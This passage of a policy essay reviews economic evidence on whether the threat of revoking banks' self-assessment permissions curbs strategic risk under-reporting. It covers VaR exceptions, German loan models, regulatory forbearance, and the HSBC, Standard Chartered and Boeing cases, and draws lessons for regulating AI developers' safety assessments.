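Colliard distinguishes deliberate understatement from honest error by checking whether the errors follow the bank's incentives. Economists have run versions of this check on real banks, mostly with trading data, because a one-day VaR can be compared with the actual result a day later. All the trading banks in these studies could lose their permission. Under the Basel framework, as Sizova describes it, a supervisor may disallow a bank's model after five to nine exceptions in a year and does disallow it at ten. A bank could therefore count how many exceptions it was from losing its model.

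### Trading banks that ran short of capital

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses the reported VaR and exceptions of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, a total of 497 quarterly observations. It tests whether exceptions became more frequent after a bank's equity (the owners' money as a share of its assets) fell.

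When a bank's equity falls, it gains more from an optimistic report (g in the deterrence inequality), because new capital costs most when a bank has little capital. Delay also becomes more valuable, because the penalty for too many exceptions comes quarters later, when the bank may be able to raise money on better terms.

Exceptions suit this question better than VaR itself. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but an accurate model should still produce only about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. If exceptions rise after equity falls, the bank's reports have become less accurate, whether or not its risk changed.

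After a fall in equity of one standard deviation, a bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, against a sample average of 0.54. The regression controls for lasting differences between banks, such as a poor risk department, and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter, such as a market crash. Begley and colleagues estimate that such a bank reported a VaR roughly 20% too low. The average capital charge for trading risk in their sample was $1.67 billion in 2008, and a fifth of that is about $330 million.

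The effect was larger where the bank had more to gain. It was more than twice the normal size at banks with large trading businesses, and nearly twice the normal size after a bank's share price had dropped by 5% or more. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one-standard-deviation difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

This evidence comes mostly from a crisis, though. Exceptions averaged 0.09 a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013, and the link with equity comes mainly from the most stressed quarters. The link may therefore have an innocent explanation. A bank caught unprepared by the crisis would have lost a lot of money, reducing its equity, while its outdated model kept producing exceptions. The result held when Begley and colleagues left out all of 2007, left out the Lehman quarter, or controlled for the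 bank's recent exceptions, but none of these checks fully separates banks with bad models from banks that reported dishonestly.

### The first penalty threshold

The structure of the Basel penalty offers a better way to separate them. A bank with five exceptions within a year gets a higher multiplier and must prove to its supervisor that its model is sound. Begley and colleagues counted each bank's exceptions over the previous three quarters. A bank with three or fewer could expect to finish the year below five, so it had a reason to report cautiously and stay below that threshold. A bank with four to eight could expect to incur the penalty even if its next report was honest.

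The incentive changes abruptly between a bank's third exception and its fourth. A single exception is largely luck, so the quality of the bank's model shouldn't change abruptly at the same point. A jump in later exceptions there therefore suggests that banks were responding to the incentive.

Banks just above the threshold averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, almost five times the 0.50 averaged by banks just below it. Low equity also had a stronger effect above the threshold. The researchers found nothing comparable when they tested invented thresholds.

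The "five times" figure needs caution because only 24 bank-quarters fall between the first and second thresholds. The raw averages also don't adjust for timing, and banks with several recent exceptions were probably often in the middle of the crisis. In a regression that controls for the bank, the quarter and the level of equity, the gap is 0.62 standard deviations, or about 1.15 exceptions, which is roughly half the raw gap of 2.1.

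If the interpretation is right, banks responded more to how much the next exception would add to their penalty than to the size of the penalty they already faced. The multiplier jumps at the fifth exception, rises in much smaller steps up to the tenth and then stops rising. A bank with five exceptions also faces inspections and paperwork, which increase little with further exceptions. After the fifth, a bank therefore has little more to lose from another exception until revocation becomes likely.

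Revocation is supposed to supply that missing step at ten exceptions, but the study doesn't test whether it did. Begley and colleagues had only 29 observations in the top group, and banks there have conflicting incentives. The flat multiplier gives them a reason to report optimistically, but they may also fear losing their permission. The regressions show no sign that this fear restrained weak banks. The link between low equity and later exceptions was, if anything, stronger in the top group than below the first threshold, although the difference was not statistically significant.

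An AI regulator could easily build the same flaw into its own scheme. Suppose a developer's first proven error leads to a year of intrusive inspections, and further errors have no consequences until the regulator revokes the permission. A developer already under inspection would then have little reason to be careful with its next assessment, unless it believed revocation was close.

### German loans

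Basel II, a revision of the international rules that took effect in 2007, extended internal models from trading to lending. For each borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default within a year, and a formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement. In Germany, 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted the new approach. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied these banks' corporate loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012 in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*.

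Each bank moved its loan portfolios to the new approach one at a time, as supervisors approved the models. So for several years, the same bank had some loans for which its own estimate determined the capital requirement, and others for which it made the same kind of estimate but a fixed rule set the requirement. The table gives the average estimated and actual default rates for both groups.

| Year | Estimate sets capital: estimated | Estimate sets capital: actual | Fixed rule sets capital: estimated | Fixed rule sets capital: actual |
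|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

The banks' risk estimates were too low every year where they affected capital and slightly too high where they didn't. An unexpected recession would have pushed both groups in the same direction.

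The size of the shortfall varies between versions of the paper. In the 2016 version, it is 0.5 to 1 percentage point. In the 2021 version, the yearly averages range from 0.3 points in 2010 to 1.5 in 2008, with an average of about 0.8. The abstract of the 2022 journal article still concludes that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more where they gained more, but it gives no figure for the shortfall.

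A stricter comparison uses firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where only one bank's estimate of the firm's probability of default counted towards its capital requirement. That probability doesn't depend on the terms of a particular loan, so both banks were estimating the same thing. The estimates that counted were 22% to 29% lower. Raising a typical estimate by that much would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

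Required capital rises fastest with default probability for the safest borrowers, so understating their probability saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. For every €100 of unsecured lending in that group, banks needed €1.90 of capital on their own figures and would have needed €6.10 on the actual default rate. Across all the model-based loans, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities than better capitalised banks for the same firm in the same year.

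The banks seem to have charged borrowers for risk that they left out of their reports to the supervisor, which suggests that they knew about it. Interest rates averaged 8.8% on loans whose risk estimates counted and 7.9% on the others. For the same firm in the same year, the difference was between one and two percentage points. The exact size is doubtful because Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment schedules and company accounts, and the same-firm comparison rests on only 1,677 observations.

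The low estimates could also have a more innocent explanation. When several banks compete to lend to a firm, the one whose model happens to be most optimistic about that firm offers the best terms and wins the loan. The estimates in the data would then be too low on average even if every bank reported honestly. Behn and colleagues take this possibility seriously and can't rule it out, although it doesn't easily explain the higher interest rates.

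The understatement came mainly from new loans. Banks did not noticeably cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the model approach, perhaps because a supervisor could easily have seen the change. But by 2009, loans made in the year after the reform had an estimation error about 0.8 percentage points worse than those made in the year before it, and by 2010 the difference was about one point. It is much harder for a supervisor to see that a first estimate is too low, and supervisors were checking hundreds of models without data on the interest rates. An AI regulator would have the same trouble with a developer's first assessment of a new model.

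The German results are weaker evidence about revocation than the trading data. The paper describes yearly validation of the models and a duty to adjust those that prove wrong, but it doesn't discuss supervisors taking a permission away. It says loans moved to the new approach "irrevocably", but this means that a bank could not later pull individual loans out. The German data do show clearly that self-assessment responds strongly to a reward for optimism, even when a supervisor has approved every model in advance.

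### How a model becomes optimistic

A bank can do all of this without falsifying a number. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, uses reports from 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019 to examine three choices that the rules leave open.

A bank can choose to simulate losses by replaying past market movements or by using a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates a wider range of random scenarios. Monte Carlo gave estimates about 10% higher. The bank also chooses how to calculate losses over ten days, the period that the capital rules use. It can model the ten days directly or multiply its one-day VaR by the square root of ten, which gave a figure about 13% higher. Finally, it chooses how much past data to include, subject to a minimum of one year. Banks that used more than the minimum reported about 50% more risk.

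Supervisors permit all of these options, and outside volatile periods the lower figures did not lead to frequent exceptions or penalties. Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. One of the three choices fits this pattern poorly, because these banks were less likely to model the ten days directly, even though direct modelling lowers the figure by the paper's own estimates. The other two choices fit.

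Begley and colleagues found something similar from outside the banks. A bank's VaR should rise after turbulent markets, but it rose less at banks with low equity, which suggests that those banks used their discretion over volatility assumptions to keep VaR down. The statistical evidence for this (p = 0.08) is weaker than for their main result.

These choices closely resemble those an AI developer makes when it decides how long to test a model and which score counts as dangerous. Each can be defended separately. To revoke a permission because of them, a regulator would have to argue that a permitted method was the wrong one.

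### Did exceptions make banks fix their models?

If banks feared losing their permission, a run of exceptions should have led them to adopt stricter models. Sizova collected all 98 model revisions that 19 large banks disclosed between 2002 and 2016. Of these, 53 lowered the capital requirement, 30 raised it and 15 had no clear effect. Toronto-Dominion Bank was unusual in that all five of its revisions raised the requirement.

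Simply comparing exceptions with revisions would be misleading, because a careless bank might have many exceptions and few revisions. Sizova therefore isolated the exceptions that came from market turbulence hitting banks with large trading books, then estimated their effect on revisions with two models. In a linear model, each extra exception in the past year raised the chance of a switch to a stricter model by about 3 percentage points, or about 30 points for ten exceptions. In a probit model, which keeps predicted probabilities between zero and one, ten exceptions raised the chance by only about 3 points compared with none.

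Banks switched to a stricter model in about 4% of all quarters in the data, and on the probit estimate, ten exceptions did not quite double that chance. Yet the Basel framework has the supervisor disallow a model at ten exceptions. Sizova infers that national supervisors were more lenient than the Basel Committee proposed, and that banks had little incentive of their own to improve a failing model.

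The inference is reasonable but indirect, since the data show what banks disclosed about their models, not what supervisors decided. The method may also exaggerate supervisors' leniency. It isolates exceptions that result only from high market volatility, which Sizova acknowledges are much less likely to lead to a change of model. A supervisor who excused those exceptions might have been stricter about ones caused by a bad model.

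A later version of the paper gives less support to the idea that the threat of revocation works. With 17 banks and data up to 2019, Sizova finds that more past exceptions made a bank less likely to report a switch to a stricter model. Because the result changed sign between two versions with overlapping data, the safest reading is that the effect is small and hard to measure. Neither version shows banks hurrying to fix their models as revocation came closer.

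When banks did revise their models, no obvious improvement followed. In the 2021 version, when a bank switched to a stricter model, it reported about 68% more risk but also had nearly three times as many exceptions in the same quarter. Perhaps banks tightened their models just as their own markets became more volatile, in which case the revision didn't cause the exceptions. Switches to looser models are more troubling, because the following quarter had more than twice as many exceptions, and about three times as many if the bank was already paying a penalty.

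Both versions also examine a 2013 US rule that required banks to report their trading risks in more detail. In the later version, US banks reported about 35% less risk than banks elsewhere after the rule and had 50% more exceptions. Sizova takes this as a sign that banks still hide risk. But there were far fewer exceptions in those years than an accurate model would produce, so some of these banks may only have become less cautious.

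### Banks that overstated their risk

That caution is the main evidence on the other side. Before and after the crisis, the banks that Begley and colleagues studied had far fewer exceptions than an accurate model would produce. Berkowitz and O'Brien found cautious estimates at six large US banks between 1998 and 2000. Pérignon and co-authors, and later O'Brien and Szerszeń, also found that many banks overstated VaR outside crises. So for most of the period, the typical bank with a revocable permission reported more risk than it had.

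This helps to explain how a bank could choose a looser method without being penalised. Suppose a bank's VaR is 50% too high, and it shortens its data history enough to bring the figure down to the correct level. If its results follow a normal distribution, it goes from almost no exceptions to an average of 2.5 a year, still well short of five. A bank that starts out cautious can therefore lower its risk estimate when capital becomes scarce without understating its risk.

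Begley and colleagues suggest that fear of penalties may partly explain the caution, since the fifth exception costs a bank so much more than the fourth. By a rough calculation, the penalties that a bank with an accurate model incurs through bad luck add about 1.7% to its capital requirement in an average year. To get down to the pre-crisis average of 0.09 exceptions a quarter, the bank would have to report a VaR about 28% too high, which would raise its capital requirement by the same proportion, and no bank would accept that just to avoid the penalties.

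The bank might instead fear inspections, or the loss of its permission. But a VaR only 10% too high would reduce the chance of five or more exceptions from 11% to about 1%, and a bank with an accurate model is very unlikely to reach ten anyway. Fear could therefore justify a cushion of perhaps 10%, but not easily one of 28%, unless the bank doubted its own model or expected markets to become more volatile. Even a 28% cushion would not have been enough if volatility had doubled before the model adjusted, because the bank could still expect about 17 exceptions in a year.

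The banks' behaviour near the threshold doesn't support the fear explanation well either. Banks with two or three recent exceptions had the most reason to be careful, but they averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for all banks below the threshold. This is weak evidence, because recent exceptions can also be a sign of a worse model or a more volatile market.

Models that adjusted slowly may explain much of the banks' caution, even if banks did not fear losing their permission. Banks typically estimated volatility from the past one to three years of data, so their models overstated risk after markets calmed and understated it when markets became turbulent. This would produce few exceptions in quiet years and many in 2007–2009, as happened. It would not explain why, within the same quarter, exceptions rose most at the banks whose equity had fallen.

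### No banks without the threat

The trading studies show that the threat of revocation was not enough to keep reports honest when capital was scarce, but it may still have had some effect. They can't measure that effect because they include no similar banks whose permission nobody could revoke. Without the threat, weak banks might have reported their VaR 40% too low instead of 20%, or they might have behaved exactly the same.

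The German study compares loans on which a low risk estimate saved the bank capital with loans on which it did not. The same supervisors oversaw both groups, so the study measures how much the capital savings tempted banks to underestimate risk, but not how much the threat of losing permission deterred them.

Comparing banks under different supervisors comes closer to testing the threat of revocation, since the threat is more credible when the supervisor is strict. Sizova added data from a World Bank survey of bank supervision to the later version of her paper, and her analysis suggests that better supervision reduces misreporting. However, better supervision involves much more than a willingness to revoke. A good supervisor may simply find errors sooner, which would raise p without changing q.

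## Supervisors' conduct: how often banks escaped the penalties they were threatened with

Supervisors' strictness was tested in March 2020, when many banks faced penalties at once. Markets fell so sharply at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic that trading losses repeatedly exceeded VaR. Under the Basel table, these exceptions would have raised banks' multipliers. Abboud and colleagues estimate that this would have increased US capital requirements by $3.3 billion, or about 9% of all the market risk capital the banks would then have needed. The banks never had to hold that extra capital. US regulators first let them keep their multipliers from the end of 2019. After collecting data on the causes, the regulators removed every exception between 6 and 27 March from the count.

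Other supervisors achieved much the same result in different ways. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase by holding less capital against risks that their VaR models leave out (Regulation Tomorrow, 2020). That relief ended on 30 September, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Prudential Regulator Announces Termination of Temporary Approach to VAR Back-Testing Exceptions* (2020). The European Central Bank (ECB) sets part of the multiplier itself, to compensate for banks possibly underestimating their risks. It lowered this part to cancel out the part that rises with exceptions, according to a notice from Malta's financial regulator, *ECB Banking Supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk* (MFSA, 2020). Both measures look odd, because they reduced the protection against gaps in banks' models just when the models were underestimating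 losses.

FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, was more careful. Its *Exemptions for supervised institutions due to the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) kept the count of exceptions at its 1 February level until 1 July. But banks still had to report and explain each new exception within a month, including its causes and whether it would remain after the model's regular recalibration. FINMA could still count new exceptions in exceptional cases.

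All of this forbearance may still have been the right decision. Abboud and colleagues, who were on the Federal Reserve's staff, argue that market conditions caused the exceptions, not flaws in the models. The nine systemically important US banks averaged 6.3 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020. The researchers ran six standard VaR models on a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best model, which updated its estimate of volatility daily, had 6 exceptions. Two models that replayed past returns had 9, and one that used week-old data and old settings had 11. The banks therefore did about as well as the best model, even though their portfolios were much more complicated. Markets were also more volatile than in the previous crisis. The S&P 500 fell 12% on its worst day, twice as much as on a one-in-a-hundred bad day in 2007–2009.

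This defence is good but incomplete. Banks tend to overstate VaR in calm markets, and Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that this cushion may have kept exceptions down in March. If a bank has this cushion and still has as many exceptions as a benchmark without one, its model is probably worse than the benchmark. An average of 6.3 could also include one bank with two exceptions and another with twelve, and a waiver by date treats them alike.

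Regulators also worried that banks would cut back trading and lending if capital requirements rose while the banks were losing money. The largest banks' trading made money overall in March, because gains on new trades exceeded losses on existing positions. But regulators could hardly have counted on that when they granted the first relief, and higher volatility had already raised capital requirements by raising VaR itself.

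### Failing in company

The US regulators continued to count exceptions outside the three-week window, most of which they attributed to month-end valuation adjustments or to risks peculiar to one bank. A bank could learn from this that it was penalized for failing alone but not for failing along with everyone else.

A model that always puts VaR about 12% too low produces around five exceptions in an ordinary year, which leads to a multiplier of 3.40. A model that is accurate in ordinary markets but leaves out the possibility of a crash produces two or three exceptions in most years and a dozen in the month of a crash. If supervisors cancel the exceptions from crashes, only the first model ever leads to a penalty. Yet the second is more dangerous, because a bank most needs its capital in a crash. Stressed VaR reduces the danger by adding capital based on a past crisis, but it helps less if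 the next crisis hits different markets.

A bank can't safely count on such treatment every time. The US window covered only 16 trading days, and regulators chose it after examining the exceptions. But newer Basel standards for trading risk make similar relief easier to grant. Under these standards, supervisors can approve internal models for individual trading desks, and a desk with too many exceptions can lose its model and fall back on the standard formula, much as an AI developer could lose permission for one type of risk. According to Abboud and colleagues, supervisors can also let desks with too many exceptions keep their models in a market crisis. Banks can therefore know in advance that the threat of revocation may not apply when many models fail together.

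The crisis of 2007–2009 would be a better test, since many more banks had models that were really bad. There is little public evidence of what supervisors did with models that reached ten exceptions, the number at which the Basel framework has them disallow a model. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, FINMA's predecessor, did investigate UBS, which had some of the largest losses. Its *Subprime Crisis* (2008) attributes the bank's write-downs mainly to organisational weaknesses and an insufficient assessment of risks, combined with exceptional markets. The commission supported the bank's own plan to correct the weaknesses and followed its progress. One would expect a regulator to treat a first serious error this way, but this response doesn't show whether UBS kept permission to use its VaR model. Sizova's inference that supervisors were more lenient than the Basel Committee intended remains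 the best available evidence, though it is indirect.

### Closing a bank is harder than revoking a permission

Economists know much more about how supervisors treat insolvent or undercapitalised banks, but this evidence is a less direct guide to how they handle self-assessment permissions. Closing a bank can interrupt payments and lending, and may oblige a deposit insurer to pay out billions at once. A bank that loses its model permission stays open. A regulator that is reluctant to close banks might therefore still be willing to revoke permissions.

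In one respect, revocation may be harder than closing a bank. A supervisor that closes an insolvent bank can point to its losses, whereas an AI regulator would have to show that an assessment was too favourable given the evidence available at the time. The developer could dispute that for years. Penalties for exceptions resemble revocation more closely than closures do, since they respond to a faulty risk estimate and leave the bank open. The 2020 waivers are therefore more worrying than their size suggests, because supervisors thought even an increase of about 10% in one type of capital requirement too disruptive. The evidence on closures is most useful for identifying when supervisors back down, and it applies more directly if revocation would force an AI developer to take its models offline.

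### Insolvent lenders that stayed open

The best-documented case is the US savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings-and-loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to fund long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When short-term interest rates climbed above 16% in 1981, many thrifts had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. According to *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993), regulators lowered the capital requirement from about 5% of assets to 4% in 1980 and 3% in 1982. They also let weak thrifts give certificates to their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), in exchange for promissory notes, and count the certificates as capital. Thrifts that had broken the old rules could then satisfy the new ones without becoming any safer.

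FSLIC did not have enough money to close every insolvent thrift. One estimate that Thomson cites put the cost of cleaning up the industry at $100 billion as early as 1982, but Congress authorised only $10.8 billion of new funding, and not until 1987. According to Brumbaugh (1989), 468 insolvent thrifts with $126 billion in assets were still operating at the end of 1986 because FSLIC could not pay to close them. Officials also had personal reasons to wait. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* argues that FSLIC's failure to record its likely losses protected the careers and reputations of its top officials.

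Philip Bartholomew of the Congressional Budget Office estimated that delay in dealing with insolvent thrifts added $66 billion to the cost of resolving them. He studied 1,130 thrifts that the government had closed or otherwise resolved since 1980, or expected to resolve in 1991. He put the cost at $127 billion in 1990 dollars, compared with $61 billion if the government had dealt with each thrift when it first became insolvent. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the estimate, adds that the thrifts had been insolvent for an average of 38 months before the government acted. The estimate depends on a model of what each thrift's assets were worth when it became insolvent, which nobody observed directly.

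Some thrifts did recover. According to the letter, about 345 that were solvent in 1991 had been insolvent at some time in the 1980s. The Budget Office expected 70% of these to fail eventually. Allowing for the survivors lowered its estimate of the cost of delay by only $1.5 billion. Thomson mentions one study, by George Benston and Mike Carhill, that found that forbearance was not particularly costly, but most other studies found the opposite.

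Forbearance also made the thrifts more reckless. Owners with no capital left could keep any profit from a risky loan and leave the losses to FSLIC. The thrifts that failed later in the decade more than doubled their assets between 1982 and 1985. To fund their growth, insolvent thrifts offered savers high interest rates, which healthy competitors had to match. By 1987, solvent thrifts in Texas were paying half a percentage point more for deposits than thrifts elsewhere. Forbearance towards AI developers could similarly harm careful ones, which would lose sales to rivals that used optimistic assessments to release early.

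FSLIC's shortage of money resembles the theoretical "too-many-to-resolve" problem, but the thrift crisis is only one case. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç looked for the same pattern in 21 emerging economies. They followed the ten largest banks in each country from 1994 to 2000, when governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks. They compared how quickly governments acted when a bank's competitors were strong and when they were weak, holding the bank's own capital and income constant.

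Governments were more lenient when the rest of the banking system was in trouble. They took over or closed banks at a rate about 15% to 40% higher when the other banks' capital ratio was at the 75th percentile than when it was at the 25th. A bad economy doesn't easily explain this, since one would expect it to cause more closures when other banks are weak. The result also held when Brown and Dinç controlled for growth, inflation, banking crises and the failing bank's debts to other banks.

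Money seems to have been part of the reason, because the effect was stronger in countries with large budget deficits. Politics mattered too, since governments were less likely to act in the second half of an electoral cycle. Brown and Dinç warn that their findings may not extend to milder interventions, for which reliable data don't exist. Revocation is milder than a takeover and doesn't require the government to pay depositors.

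### Local supervisors and local costs

Comparing strict supervisors with lenient ones is difficult because banks can choose their supervisor to some extent, and weak banks may prefer a lenient one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing federal and state examinations of the same bank. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many US banks with state charters, usually every 12 or 18 months. The law fixes the rotation in advance, so there is no reason to expect a bank's troubles to coincide with its federal examinations.

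Each examination produces a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then reversed some of these downgrades. The gap was largest in the rating of a bank's management, the component that depends most on the examiner's judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors.

State supervisors were more lenient when the local economy was weak, and local unemployment was the most important explanation that Agarwal and colleagues tested. A shortage of staff and money also contributed. The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. The abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* says that inconsistency "may" reduce the effectiveness of regulation, whereas the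 2013 draft says that it does.

American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported that state supervisors disputed the findings. They objected to some of the data and complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System, which supplied some of the tougher examiners. That is a fair reason to want someone else to repeat the study, but it doesn't explain why the difference between supervisors would grow with local unemployment.

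European supervisors had a similar conflict of interest in 2011. The European Banking Authority told 61 banks to raise their main capital ratio to 9% by June 2012, up from a required 5%, but left national supervisors to approve how their own banks would do it. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2024) compared these banks with others that did not face the new target. From 2010 to 2012, the 61 banks raised their ratios by about 2 percentage points on average. The table shows where the increase came from.

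| Source of the increase | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Smaller deductions from capital | 0.80 |
| Lower risk-weighted assets | 0.61 |
| More equity in the bank's accounts | 0.60 |

The deductions matter because some items that accountants count as equity would be of little use in a crisis. One example is future tax savings, which a bank can use only if it makes profits. Supervisors normally require banks to subtract such items from their capital. Italy let banks convert future tax savings into government-guaranteed credits, which they no longer had to subtract. In Italy and Portugal, the state also underwrote securities that counted towards the target without adding to equity. Banks could therefore report more capital without a matching increase in the owners' money, and there was no sign in the price of insuring their debt against default that investors thought them safer.

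Much of the average effect came from these two countries. In the others, it became statistically insignificant once Gropp and colleagues controlled for differences between banks, although weakly capitalised banks there also reduced their deductions. Supervisors were more lenient in countries where they had more discretion and where banks expected to tighten lending. These explanations are tentative because the comparison included only 18 countries.

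Forbearance of this kind would be difficult to see from outside, because the banks met the 9% target with help from their governments, and no supervisor had to excuse them from it. A government that wanted to protect an AI developer could likewise leave the threat of revocation in place and accept a more generous method of measuring risk, which would not show up in a count of revocations.

### An attempt to remove discretion

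After the savings-and-loan crisis, Congress tried to make supervisors act sooner by taking away their discretion to wait. A 1991 law introduced prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by capital and prescribes harsher measures as capital falls. A bank with total capital below 8% of its risk-weighted assets counts as undercapitalised and must produce a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets or less, its regulator must generally close it within 90 days.

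The rules had their first serious test after 2007. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the undercapitalised category or lower. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks, and 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the deposit insurance fund. The other 30 were open, no longer undercapitalised and not on the problem list.

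All 270 banks that failed after triggering prompt corrective action cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of assets. Another 25 banks failed without first triggering the rules, with a median loss of 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower under prompt corrective action, a difference that could easily be chance. *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that the average loss rate at failed banks was higher than before the rules existed. The severity of the crisis may explain some of the increase, since regulators told GAO that the rules were not meant for such a sudden decline.

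The main fault was that the rules were triggered by a fall in a bank's capital, which happens only after the bank recognises losses and may come long after its loans have gone bad. Nearly half of the banks that failed after triggering the rules had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. Other indicators showed trouble earlier. At the end of 2007, before most of the failures, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed and 1.0% at comparable healthy banks.

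Regulators usually knew a bank was in trouble before it failed. They had put more than 80% of the failed banks in one sample on a watch list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. They could have acted under their ordinary powers, but in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before the bank failed or triggered the mandatory rules. Those rules forced regulators to act only when action achieved little, so they were free to delay during the earlier period when it might have helped.

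GAO had warned of this as early as 1991, when it found that a bank's capital usually fell only after other problems had appeared, and that regulators should have been more forceful in 37 of the 72 cases it examined. In 2007, just before the failures began, GAO found that regulators were generally applying the new rules as the law required, but it repeated the warning about capital. The number of undercapitalised banks and thrifts had fallen from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, helped by a strong economy, so good compliance in those years was little evidence of how well the rules would work in a crisis.

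The case for prompt corrective action is better than the losses suggest. Officials told GAO that many banks hold more capital than the minimum to avoid triggering mandatory measures. If so, the rules may have prevented some failures, a benefit that a study of failed banks would not show. Regulators also said the rules helped state supervisors close banks despite strong pressure to spare them. A mandatory rule can relieve a regulator of blame for an unpopular decision.

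The largest banks had more hope of escaping penalties. The 1991 law contained an exemption for systemic risk, which the financial authorities could invoke if they acted jointly and with the President's agreement (Shull, 2012, *Too Big to Fail*). The law's drafters expected the exemption to be used rarely. During the crisis, the government used emergency powers to support some large banks, and some officials told GAO that big banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive money or time.

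An automatic trigger for AI would need an early measure that the developer cannot easily influence. For example, the regulator could repeat a random selection of the developer's tests before each release, and be required to revoke the permission if its results were much worse than the developer's three times in two years. This could lead to revocation long before an accident. A trigger based on reported incidents would probably repeat the mistake of 1991. However, random retests would produce false alarms, and a regulator that had to punish a developer for bad luck would soon ask for an exemption.

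### Two threats in 2012

The evidence so far suggests that supervisors back down when carrying out a threat would hurt them or the people they answer to. Comparing two British-based banks that broke US financial rules may help show whether a regulator with less at stake would be more credible.

HSBC admitted in December 2012 that its inadequate controls against money laundering had allowed Mexican drug traffickers to move at least $881 million through the bank. It paid about $1.9 billion, and the US Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution and drop the charges if the bank reformed. HSBC could have lost its licence to operate in the United States if it had been convicted, and British officials had warned American officials that prosecution might endanger financial stability.

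On 6 August 2012, New York State's Department of Financial Services, an agency less than a year old, accused Standard Chartered of hiding about $250 billion of transactions for Iranian clients. It ordered the bank to explain why it should keep its New York licence, which it needed to process dollar payments there directly. The bank's shares fell 16% the next day. The bank settled for $340 million on 14 August, the day before a scheduled hearing, while federal authorities were still working on their own case.

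The state regulator had much less reason to fear the consequences than the federal prosecutors in the HSBC case. Most of Standard Chartered's customers were in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and few were New York voters. Agarwal and colleagues found state supervisors more lenient than federal ones towards local banks, so being a state agency does not by itself make a regulator tough. How much of the disruption would fall on the regulator's own jurisdiction seems to matter more.

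Two cases can't establish this. The banks had committed different offences, HSBC was much larger, and it faced a criminal conviction while Standard Chartered faced a licence hearing. Benjamin Lawsky, the head of the New York agency, also had a new institution's reputation to build. Standard Chartered settled, evidently because it thought the risk of losing its licence was too high, so nobody learned whether New York would have revoked it.

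The threat had less effect on the bank's later conduct. In 2014, Standard Chartered paid the same agency another $300 million because it had not fixed problems in its system for detecting suspicious transactions, although the first settlement required it to. The agency had shown that it could frighten the bank into paying, but also that it would accept money and leave the licence in place.

A regulator that bears little of the disruption from revoking a licence still imposes it on others. If New York had revoked the licence, businesses in Asia and Africa that relied on the bank for dollar payments would have suffered, though they had no say in the decision. An AI regulator with no local developer to protect might threaten revocation more convincingly than one in the developer's home state. But if revocation took models offline, it could harm hospitals and businesses elsewhere.

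## Case histories from other industries: withdrawing authority from firms the public depends on

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, relies on Boeing's own employees for much of the work of certifying Boeing's planes. In 2019 the FAA took back part of that work and kept it for almost six years, even though this meant disrupting an American firm with only one rival of similar size in passenger jets.

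### Boeing

Boeing's arrangement with the FAA is probably the closest thing in another industry to a self-assessment permission for AI. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit of Boeing employees acts on the FAA's behalf, checking designs against the safety rules, inspecting finished aircraft and issuing certificates. The statute on govinfo lets the FAA rescind a delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate, and eCFR's *§ 183.67 Transferability and duration* lets it end a company's whole ODA on the same terms. The FAA therefore doesn't have to prove that an assessment was too favourable before withdrawing the authority.

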